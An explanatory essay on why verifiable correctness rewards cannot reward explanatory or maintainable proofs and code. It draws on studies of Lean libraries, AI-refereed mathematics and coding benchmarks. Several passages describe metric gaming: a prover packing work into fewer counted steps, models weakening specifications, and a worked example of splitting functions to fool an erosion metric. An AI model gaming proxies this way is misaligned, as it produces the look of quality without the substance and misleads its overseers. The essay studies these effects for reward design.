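# Rewarding explanatory quality when verifiers only check correctness

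## What a correctness reward can and cannot distinguish

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an AI system attempts a problem many times, a computer program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the method as training language models against signals that a machine can check, rather than against models of what people prefer. Its examples include unit tests for programs and exact matches for mathematical answers. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easy to run.

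Those checks cover correctness, but people who read proofs and programs usually want more. A mathematician may accept that a theorem holds and still complain that the proof gives no idea why, and a programmer may accept that code works but dread changing it. Philosophers and mathematicians call a proof *explanatory* when it shows why its theorem is true, though they disagree about what this consists in. Whether training could also reward explanatory quality is an open question, and the answer depends first on what a correctness reward can distinguish.

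### Proof checkers and test suites

A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an output. In mathematics the usual verifier is a proof assistant, and much AI work uses one called Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A Lean user starts with a statement to prove, called the goal, and reduces it to simpler goals with commands called *tactics*. One tactic introduces a variable, another rewrites an expression using a known equation, and others try to prove a whole inequality automatically. When no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the complete proof that the tactics generated. Acceptance depends only on the kernel, so tactics can be untrusted programs, as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

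Most Lean proofs also use Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Human reviewers read contributions to Mathlib before accepting them, so its proofs have met standards of style and usefulness that the kernel does not check. This makes the library a natural point of comparison for machine-written proofs.

According to Jiang and colleagues, a kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that one particular formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and library. It does not show whether the formal statement captures what its author meant, whether the result is new or significant, or whether the proof would help anyone understand the theorem.

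For programs, the common verifier is a *test suite*, which runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, point out that a suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a program can pass and still be wrong on the rest. Program verifiers close this gap by proving that the code meets a formal specification on every input. One of the paper's examples is a routine that searches a list for a number. The three clauses of its specification require it to return the position of the first match, or the length of the list if there is no match. These clauses fully determine the answer but place no condition on readability, so a short loop satisfies them, and so does a convoluted program full of needless variables that returns the same positions.

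Ma and colleagues worry about a different loophole, in which a model weakens the specification or assumes what it should have proved, and they built an audit to catch both. These loopholes concern correctness, so even a verifier without them would treat the loop and the tangled code the same.

### From acceptance to training pressure

The simplest reward that a verifier can supply is

R = 1 if the verifier accepts the output, and R = 0 if it does not.

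This is a *correctness reward*. A reward does not change a model by itself, though. The training method has to turn it into a decision about which outputs to make more likely, and a popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does this by comparison. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*:

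advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − (average of R over the group).

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt (the word fragments and symbols the model writes in sequence) more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves their probability unchanged.

GRPO in its original form also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, and they proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. The undivided form is also easier to follow by hand. With four attempts at a problem there are only five possible outcomes:

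| Attempts accepted | Average reward | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

The values in the table don't depend on what an accepted attempt looks like. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten Lean proofs. In one case, their system took a machine-written proof of a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates and cut it from 1,097 tokens to 76. Lean accepts both versions. Suppose a model produced both among its four attempts, along with one more accepted proof and one failure. Both versions would get +0.25, and the failure would get −0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation would change these values to about +0.58 and −1.73, but the two versions would still tie.

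If the fourth attempt also passes, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the longest attempt is fourteen times the length of the shortest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups that carry no signal "silent" and describes how another variant, DAPO, removes them from training. So the better a model gets at a set of problems, the less training signal a correctness reward provides on them. On a problem that the model always solves, only quality is left to improve, and only a reward that scores quality among accepted outputs could improve it.

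Groups also provide no training signal when every attempt fails, and researchers have put considerable work into fixing this. Ma and colleagues give a failed program partial credit for the share of proof obligations (the separate logical conditions that the verifier must establish) it meets. On one benchmark, their trained system produced verified code for 93.5% of held-out problems, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) does something similar for proofs. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05 and each tactic from the error onwards scores −0.1. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1, even one that did no useful work. These rewards make much finer distinctions among failures but do little or nothing to distinguish one success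 from another.

Length is a complication, because the standard GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the attempt's length. If we treat the two Putnam proofs' lengths as counts of the model's own tokens, each token of the short proof would carry a weight of 0.25/76, or about 0.0033, and each token of the long one 0.25/1,097, or about 0.0002. Liu and colleagues show that this favours shorter correct answers but longer incorrect ones, because a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. Some training runs therefore have a mild preference for short correct outputs, but it comes from the averaging, not the verifier, and Dr. GRPO removes it.

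### Why accepted outputs might still grow

If a correctness reward gives short and long accepted proofs the same score, it cannot directly encourage longer proofs. It can do so only through the chance of acceptance, in at least two plausible ways.

The first route is that the reward does not penalize redundant steps. A model that states an intermediate claim it may not need loses no reward if the claim goes unused, and gains reward if the claim helps a later step go through. The second route is automation. A powerful automatic tactic may settle a goal that the model could have settled with one well-chosen fact. If the model cannot reliably pick that fact, the tactic is more likely to succeed. Both habits should become more common over many rounds of training, but this is an inference from the form of the reward, and there is less evidence for it than one might expect.

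Gu and colleagues assert that provers trained by reinforcement learning produce convoluted, bloated and over-automated proofs because correctness is their only reward signal. However, their experiments are about shortening such proofs and don't test what made them long. *LeanPolish* (2026), which also compresses Lean proofs, likewise observes that provers trained on binary success produce long proofs. This correlation would appear even if the length came from elsewhere, such as the proofs the models learned from before reinforcement learning.

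*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures finished proofs, and its results roughly fit both routes. In OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean mathematics, 40% of proofs are larger than they would be without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs are also longer, mostly because they call more automation. But Aryal did not vary the training, so these results cannot show that the reward produced the pattern.

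The most direct measurement suggests that a correctness reward does not reliably make proofs longer. Kim and Yun tracked the average length of their models' proofs during training under a reward for outcomes only, a reward for tactics only, and the two combined. Length stayed stable under all three, including the outcome-only reward, where such an effect should have appeared.

This should count against the simple story, though perhaps not heavily. The run was small, with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 10,000 samples. The starting models had already learned from many machine-generated proofs, so any inflation might have happened earlier. The setup also worked against long proofs, because the training formula divided by length, as described above, and any proof that Lean could not check within 15 seconds counted as a failure. Kim and Yun tried several time limits, found that 10 or 15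 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, and suggested that the tighter limit steers training towards shorter and more efficient proofs. If they are right, the time limit was also acting as a hidden penalty on length.

### Charging for steps

One obvious response is to penalize reasoning steps explicitly. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. According to the news article *DeepMind's latest*, AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each reasoning step, to encourage short, elegant proofs.

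Here the number of steps is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality someone wants. Proxies are attractive because a machine can compute them, but training improves the proxy by any available means, including some that don't improve the quality itself.

In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a small prover, modelled on AlphaProof, that searches for a proof one tactic at a time. The model learns to estimate how many tactics remain, and the search favors branches with low estimates. Late in training, they also kept at most two successful proofs per theorem, choosing those with the fewest estimated tactics. On 151 competition problems that every version of the model they compared could solve, the average proof fell from 21.7 steps before reinforcement learning to 5.2 at the end.

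Over the same period the median step grew from 19 characters to 66. The share of steps using a Lean symbol that runs one tactic on every goal left by another rose from 2.9% to 23.9%. The median time Lean needed to run a step rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. The model had learned to pack several operations into what the search counted as one step. Wang and colleagues think part of the change is a real improvement, since the later proofs make more use of helpful intermediate results. They also acknowledge that the model increasingly exploits constructions that reduce the number of counted steps without reducing the underlying work. The step count alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

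### Two proofs about a calculator

A small example from the philosopher Marc Lange separates these issues cleanly. The digits on a calculator keypad stand in a square:

```
7 8 9
4 5 6
1 2 3
```

Reading the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a "calculator number". The bottom row gives 123321, and the left column, read upwards, gives 147741. Each of the eight lines can be read in two directions, which makes sixteen calculator numbers, all divisible by 37.

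Proof A checks that each of the sixteen numbers is divisible by 37: 123321 is 37 × 3333, 147741 is 37 × 3993, and so on. The proof is complete and its logic is valid.

Proof B starts from the fact that the three digits on any of these lines are evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The spacing d is 1 along a row read from left to right and 3 up a column, it is 2 or 4 along the diagonals read upwards, and it changes sign when the direction reverses. Writing the six-digit number out by place value gives

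100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a
= 111111a + 12210d
= 1221(91a + 10d).

Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is a multiple of 37. The same algebra shows that every calculator number is also a multiple of 3 and 11, and it applies to numbers that the keypad does not produce. For example, the digits 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced in value but do not lie on a line on the keypad, and 135531 is 37 × 3663.

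Lange thinks Proof B explains the result, while Proof A leaves it looking like a coincidence. A verifier accepts both, so each earns R = 1. If they are in the same group of attempts, they also get the same advantage.

Penalising each proof step would not help here and might do harm, because it would favour Proof A, which explains less. Lean has a tactic, `decide`, that settles finite questions by computing the answer, so a formal version of Proof A can consist of a single command. A formal version of Proof B has to state the general formula, prove it, and apply it to the sixteen cases.

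What makes Proof B better than Proof A, and can anyone measure that difference well enough to reward it?

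## What AI-written proofs look like

Mathematicians often complained in 2026 that AI-written proofs were hard to follow. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report objections that such proofs are difficult to interpret, dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". But complaints can't show how common the problem is, or whether human proofs would do better under the same scrutiny. Answering these questions requires comparing many proofs, which is easiest in Lean because a program can go through every proof in a library.

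### Six libraries against Mathlib

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares six Lean libraries with Mathlib. CSLib, which covers computer science, and PhysLib, which covers physics, are human-written, and the other four are AI-generated. Atlas comes from Meta, and Tau Ceti is an open library with nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. FormalFrontier is a collection of 44 libraries that formalize textbooks and research papers. CSLib Frontier builds on CSLib and also covers computer science.

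Asher and Pellegrino call a library "human-written" if people review every contribution, even if an AI tool drafted some of the code, and "AI-generated" if AI systems write it with little or no line-by-line human review. So the study partly compares reviewed code with unreviewed code, and some of the differences might shrink if people reviewed the AI libraries as strictly as they review Mathlib.

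The study's main measure of proof structure is the number of *inline claims*, which are facts that an author states and proves in the middle of another proof, usually with Lean's `have` tactic. The algebra behind the calculator numbers gives an example:

```
theorem calculator (a d : ℤ) :
    (37 : ℤ) ∣ 100000*a + 10000*(a+d) + 1000*(a+2*d)
      + 100*(a+2*d) + 10*(a+d) + a := by
  have key : 100000*a + 10000*(a+d) + 1000*(a+2*d)
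      + 100*(a+2*d) + 10*(a+d) + a = 1221*(91*a + 10*d) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact Dvd.dvd.mul_right (by norm_num) _
```

The inline claim is `key`, a name that exists only from the line that introduces it to the end of this proof, like a local variable in a function. Someone who needs the same formula for another theorem, such as one about divisibility by 11, cannot cite `key` and has to prove the formula again. If whoever wrote this proof had stated the formula as a separate theorem, called a *helper lemma*, both proofs could have used it.

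Three other statistics concern how easily people can build on a library. Other files can't use a declaration (a theorem, definition or other named item) that its author marks as *private*. An *instance* registers an object as an example of a general structure. Once the integers are registered as a ring, for example, every theorem about rings applies to them automatically. *Explicit arguments* are the objects a user has to supply when applying a theorem. Mathlib contributors usually don't require users to supply arguments that Lean can infer from the others.

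| Library | Inline claims per theorem | Theorems with an inline claim | Instances | Private | Theorems with 3+ explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 10% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib (human) | 0.31 | 15% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib (human) | 0.64 | 21% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier (AI) | 0.81 | 25% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
| Tau Ceti (AI) | 0.89 | 30% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
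| CSLib Frontier (AI) | 1.61 | 37% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas (AI) | 3.22 | 49% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |
| Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs (human) | 0.89 | 31% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% |

Proofs in the AI libraries are also longer, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens against 10 to 17 in the human-written libraries. The gap is spread across many proofs. In Atlas, nearly one theorem in five has at least five inline claims, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. The AI proofs contain more claims even relative to their number of steps, with 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written libraries.

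The evidence on reuse is less clear. Declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once make up 61% of the text in Atlas and 51% in CSLib Frontier, compared with 31% in Mathlib. But the figures for FormalFrontier (37%) and Tau Ceti (42%) are slightly below PhysLib's 43%.

Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen statistics and reported the ones that best illustrated the differences, so the reported numbers probably make the two groups look further apart than a random selection would. Their appendix lists the rest, and the AI libraries look ordinary on some of them. In each of the four AI libraries, at most 2% of theorems appear twice, and Mathlib's figure is also 2%. Between 30% and 54% of the AI libraries' definitions have fewer than three theorems about them, compared with 57% in Mathlib.

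### Purpose, age and subject

The last row of the table gives the strongest reason not to blame AI for the proof structure. It covers an archive of one-off proofs and counterexamples that Mathlib's community writes and reviews but keeps outside the main library. The archive is almost identical to Tau Ceti on inline claims, so people evidently write proofs like this too when they only want the theorem. But it resembles the rest of Mathlib on instances, private declarations and explicit arguments, so purpose does not explain why Tau Ceti differs from Mathlib on those measures.

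Asher and Pellegrino argue against the idea that inline claims pile up because a library aims at a few target theorems. If that were the cause, the claims would be concentrated in theorems that nothing else uses, but the opposite is true in every library. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use average 3.47 inline claims, and unused ones average 2.17. Asher and Pellegrino conclude that the difference does not come from what the libraries are for, which seems too strong given the archive. Someone who writes a lemma only to reach one target has little reason to make it tidier than the target.

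Aryal controlled better for purpose by comparing OpenAI's library with two human research projects as well as Mathlib. Each project set out to formalize a particular result. The human research proofs had a median of 29 steps per theorem, against 27 for OpenAI's and 18.5 for Mathlib's, and left about as many hypotheses unused as OpenAI's. But OpenAI's proofs made nearly twice as many intermediate claims per hundred steps as the human research proofs, and 40% of them were larger with their claims than without, compared with 26%. This suggests that purpose explains the extra length relative to Mathlib but not the extra claims, though the evidence from only two human projects is not conclusive.

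The libraries also differ in age and subject matter. People have been refactoring Mathlib for years, while the six other libraries are younger. Mathlib's subject areas range from 0.03 to 0.52 inline claims per theorem, and human-written PhysLib is above all of them. CSLib and CSLib Frontier come closest to a comparison within one subject. CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and a median proof of 12 tokens, while CSLib Frontier has 1.61 and 34. But these two also differ in aim, and CSLib Frontier has almost forty times as many lines.

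It is also unclear how these statistics relate to explanation. Private declarations and missing instances make a library harder to build on, but they don't make any single proof harder to understand. Inline claims might even help a reader, because each one states what the next few lines will establish, whereas a ten-token proof may call one automatic tactic and show none of the reasoning. Mathlib's contributors use about three quarters of their own intermediate claims only once, by Aryal's count, so those claims organize proofs without shortening them. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether their statistics track what reviewers and maintainers mean by quality.

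Individual proofs can be far worse than the medians suggest. Gu and colleagues cite Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as its informal counterpart by character count. That ratio overstates the waste, because formal proofs usually have to include steps that a human reader would fill in without noticing. But Gu and colleagues' shortening model still cut Seed-Prover's proofs from that Olympiad by 49%, so much of their length was unnecessary.

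### Euclid from the ground up

AI systems might write more naturally in prose than in Lean. Li and colleagues tested this by asking three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions available at each point. They compared these proofs with Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid's.

Euclid's proofs average 314 words in the translation, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra's, 568 for Claude Opus 4.6's and 702 for Claude Fable 5.1's. Foundations (definitions, postulates and common notions) make up about 13% of Euclid's citations, about 40% of Opus's and nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's. Li and colleagues call this heavier reliance on foundations "building from the ground up".

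Part of the gap must come from the instructions. The models were told to write step-by-step proofs and list every element used, while Euclid often leaves obvious principles unstated. An AI judge decided that about 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's path and differed only in how detailed their citations were. But the models also cited propositions from further back than Euclid did, and listing every element matters less for those citations. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

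Li and colleagues expect proofs of this kind to be harder to read, though they did not test readers, and one of their own examples suggests that the opposite can happen. Proposition 18 of Book V states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction, using three earlier propositions. Opus used none of these and worked directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, a : b = c : d means that for all positive whole numbers m and n,

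ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd.

A direct argument from here can be very short. Suppose first that n is greater than m. Subtracting mb from both sides reduces the comparison of m(a + b) with nb to that of ma with (n − m)b. Subtracting md likewise reduces the comparison of m(c + d) with nd to that of mc with (n − m)d. By assumption, these two reduced comparisons come out the same way. If n is not greater than m, then m(a + b) exceeds nb and m(c + d) exceeds nd. The two new ratios therefore satisfy the definition.

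This argument shows that adding b to a shifts the multiple of b in the comparison from n − m to n. Many readers would probably prefer it to a proof by contradiction. Going back to definitions can make a proof longer, but it can also show why a theorem holds, and counting citations does not distinguish between these two effects.

### What expert referees objected to

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten research problems whose human solutions were still unpublished. About 30 mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions, mainly for correctness, but they also commented on exposition. They repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes only by appealing to "standard arguments".

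This finding covers rejected solutions, where the skimmed step was often a gap in the proof. One solution to a problem about matroids was clearly written, but it spent a long time on easy material and then gave only a vague paragraph where the crucial argument should have been. A sound verifier would catch this correctness failure if someone formalized the proof, but referees still have to spend time reading it. In the third batch, in October 2026, incorrect solutions could score below zero, while blank ones scored zero. According to Jiang and colleagues, this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

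The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, rating them essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, and the imbalance appears in some of these too. All four solutions to a topology problem passed, though they explained standard facts at unnecessary length and omitted some less standard arguments. A combinatorics solution justified the step (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

Two solutions to a problem in lattice theory were correct and earned the top rating, but referees found them unilluminating. One followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but a referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The other contained technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that one referee found it hard to check line by line, and another referee thought it powered through the steps with little organization or insight.

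The referees praised other solutions. They thought one in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than typical human work, apart from its missing citations. On the topology problem, one system recognized that the object in question was really a sphere. Most topologists would take this approach, and it gave a stronger result than the other solutions did. Another system's solution to that problem was correct but far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards. Both systems ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the model alone doesn't determine how well a proof is written.

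The experiment had no human baseline. All 39 solutions were written by AI, and the referees knew this. Human authors also skip hard steps and over-explain easy ones, and the experiment cannot show whether they do it less.

### Proofs that people later explained

An opaque proof can become understandable once experts explain it. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) describes several AI results from 2026 that experts later explained. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The counterexample used an unexpected construction from algebraic number theory, and experts wrote an accompanying article explaining the proof and its significance.

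The Jacobian conjecture, a purer case, states that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant must have a polynomial inverse. In July, a short AI-generated counterexample appeared on social media with no explanation. Anyone can check it by calculation, but the calculation doesn't show where it came from. The mathematician Terence Tao published a "digestion" of it a day later, and some early attempts to explain it were made with AI help.

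These cases suggest that people can often recover the ideas in AI-written proofs. But the sample is very favourable, because famous conjectures attract people willing to explain their proofs. Tau Ceti alone has 366,101 declarations, and nobody is going to write companion articles for most of them. Not every AI proof needs a companion article. Boldt describes the July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about graphs, as short and dependent on one new trick.

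There is less evidence on the proofs of autumn 2026. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced in September, has 166 pages of prose as well as Lean code. Aryal cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the two do not always match. For one estimate, the prose requires four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five. They treat this mismatch as separate from the question of whether the prose proof is correct, but it makes the code less dependable for readers looking for details missing from the prose.

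Formal checking can also establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it, whereas referees had to read and understand a proof, at least roughly, before they could vouch for it. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, dozens of people rebuilt it on their own machines within a day and several independent checkers accepted it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that this certified the proof without journal refereeing.

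### What could have caused the differences

None of these observations shows that the correctness reward is responsible, because the other researchers, like Aryal, examined finished proofs and did not vary the training. Several other causes are plausible.

Boldt suggests that models spell out routine steps because those steps occur often in their training data, while new ideas do not. If so, the imbalance that the referees noticed could arise before any reinforcement learning. Prompts could also encourage models to explain obvious steps. The one OpenAI supplied for First Proof asked for complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements. How a project is run probably matters too, since Atlas has four times as many inline claims per theorem as FormalFrontier even though AI systems wrote both.

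Separating these causes would require training copies of one model on the same problems with different rewards, then comparing the structure of their proofs as well as the length. The answer may matter less than it seems for reward design, because a correctness reward would not fix these habits, whatever their cause.

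## Programs that pass their tests but are hard to maintain

Most professional code is kept in a *repository*, a shared collection of files with a recorded history. Someone who wants to change the code submits a *patch*, also called a pull request, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it. A patch can pass its tests and still disappoint the maintainers for two different reasons.

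Tests can miss errors. Ma and colleagues addressed this by training a model against a program verifier, and the share of real software issues the model fixed, judged by held-out tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so those tests may reject other valid solutions. Better verifiers could fix both problems, since both concern correctness.

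The other reason is that the code is correct but hard to read, review or change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give a neat example from a benchmark that their company, Cognition, built with open-source maintainers. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function, `LOG_WARNING`, which prints to the standard error stream. For a warning with several lines, the maintainer wanted code like this:

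```
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk almost full\n"
              << "Delete some files\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk almost full\n";
std::cerr << "Delete some files\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same stream, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. But the second relies on `LOG_WARNING` always writing to `std::cerr`. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of the second version's warning will go there.

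### What maintainers reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to work with. Only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that repairing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a whole task.

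Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) instead asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this noise. Even after scaling, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

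That half includes patches with errors the tests missed, so it overstates how often maintainability was the problem. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced fewer patches that failed the tests but more that passed with poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved the quality. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints.

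These models are now old, but Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has tested newer ones on 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. A "basic" solve passes all the correctness checks. A "tasteful" solve also passes a task-specific rubric, a check for bloat, and two comparisons with an expert's solution, one for general quality and one for fit with the project's conventions. The last column below is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

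| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

Newer models do better on both correctness and quality, but more than a third of Opus 5.5's correct solutions still fail on quality. The two also improve at different rates: Opus 5's solve rate was 18 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of tasteful solves was only 4 points higher. Two language models compare each solution with the expert's and might mark down a good design that differs from it, although Snorkel AI set lenient thresholds and calibrated them against human reviewers.

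### Code that agents extend themselves

Poor structure does little damage within a single patch. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents have to extend their own programs as the requirements grow. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds five more languages, so an agent that hard-codes Python at the start has to rewrite its work.

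Orlanski and colleagues track two quantities. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. To compute it, each function f gets a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points in the function plus one. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions whose CC exceeds 10.

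Verbosity averaged 0.44 across the agents' programs, compared with 0.19 across 473 human-run Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human repositories. The human sample includes mature frameworks, but hobby projects scored about the same as major ones, so maturity alone doesn't explain the gap. In one run, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent gave each of seven command-line options its own pair of near-identical branches.

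Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code as in human repositories. This comparison is less reliable, because an agent's stage adds a whole feature while a human commit may change only a few lines. There is also little sign that AI tools have greatly changed existing projects. Among 321 repositories with enough history, the median change in erosion after January 2024 was only +0.014, and some increase is normal as projects age.

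The latest models write less verbose code than earlier ones. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at extra-high reasoning effort has a verbosity of 0.158, which is below the human average, but its erosion is still 0.559.

### The company that doubled its output

The best evidence against a general decline in quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target after ten months, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written patch, developers were also no more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix than for a new feature.

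This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers usually revert a patch because it broke something rather than because it is hard to read. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability. Earlier research on maintainability is mixed. He et al. cite studies that link AI tools to technical debt and to more rewriting of recent code, and Asher and Pellegrino cite others that found greater complexity and less refactoring. But He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain.

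People at the company were also reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar trend at 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. So a merged patch is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be.

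### Whether the next change is harder

A more direct test of maintainability is whether another change to the code works. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) ran this test with four models on four benchmarks, starting the follow-up tasks from either agents' code or human code. Agents' code lowered the success rate more often. Standard maintainability metrics explained little of the difference, and the clearest signal in the code was that the agents' versions behaved in subtly different ways.

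*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) used 100 sequences of changes from 50 Python repositories and ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Maintenance was harder after the agent's changes because they had left tests failing, but the code itself was no harder to work with.

Much of the code that looks unmaintainable may actually be incorrect. That should lower our estimate of how much harm poor structure does, at least when an AI agent makes only two or three changes. Structural problems could take longer to show, and people may struggle with code that a model reads easily.

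A prompting experiment by Orlanski and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the metrics. They told agents to avoid a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, both close to or below the human averages. If its programs had become easier to extend, it should have passed more stages, but the share of stages where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The average fall across three models was only 2.4 points, and the extra instructions may have distracted the agents, but the improved erosion and verbosity scores brought no visible benefit.

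### Rewarding quality during training

A reward for low erosion would take little compute and be easy to game. For example, a program that consists of one 100-line function with 11 decision points has a CC of 12, a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and an erosion of 1. Cutting it into four 25-line functions at arbitrary places, with two or three decision points in each, lowers every CC to 3 or 4 and erosion to 0, but a reader has to follow the same logic across four functions. Wang and colleagues' theorem prover similarly packed more work into each step that the search counted.

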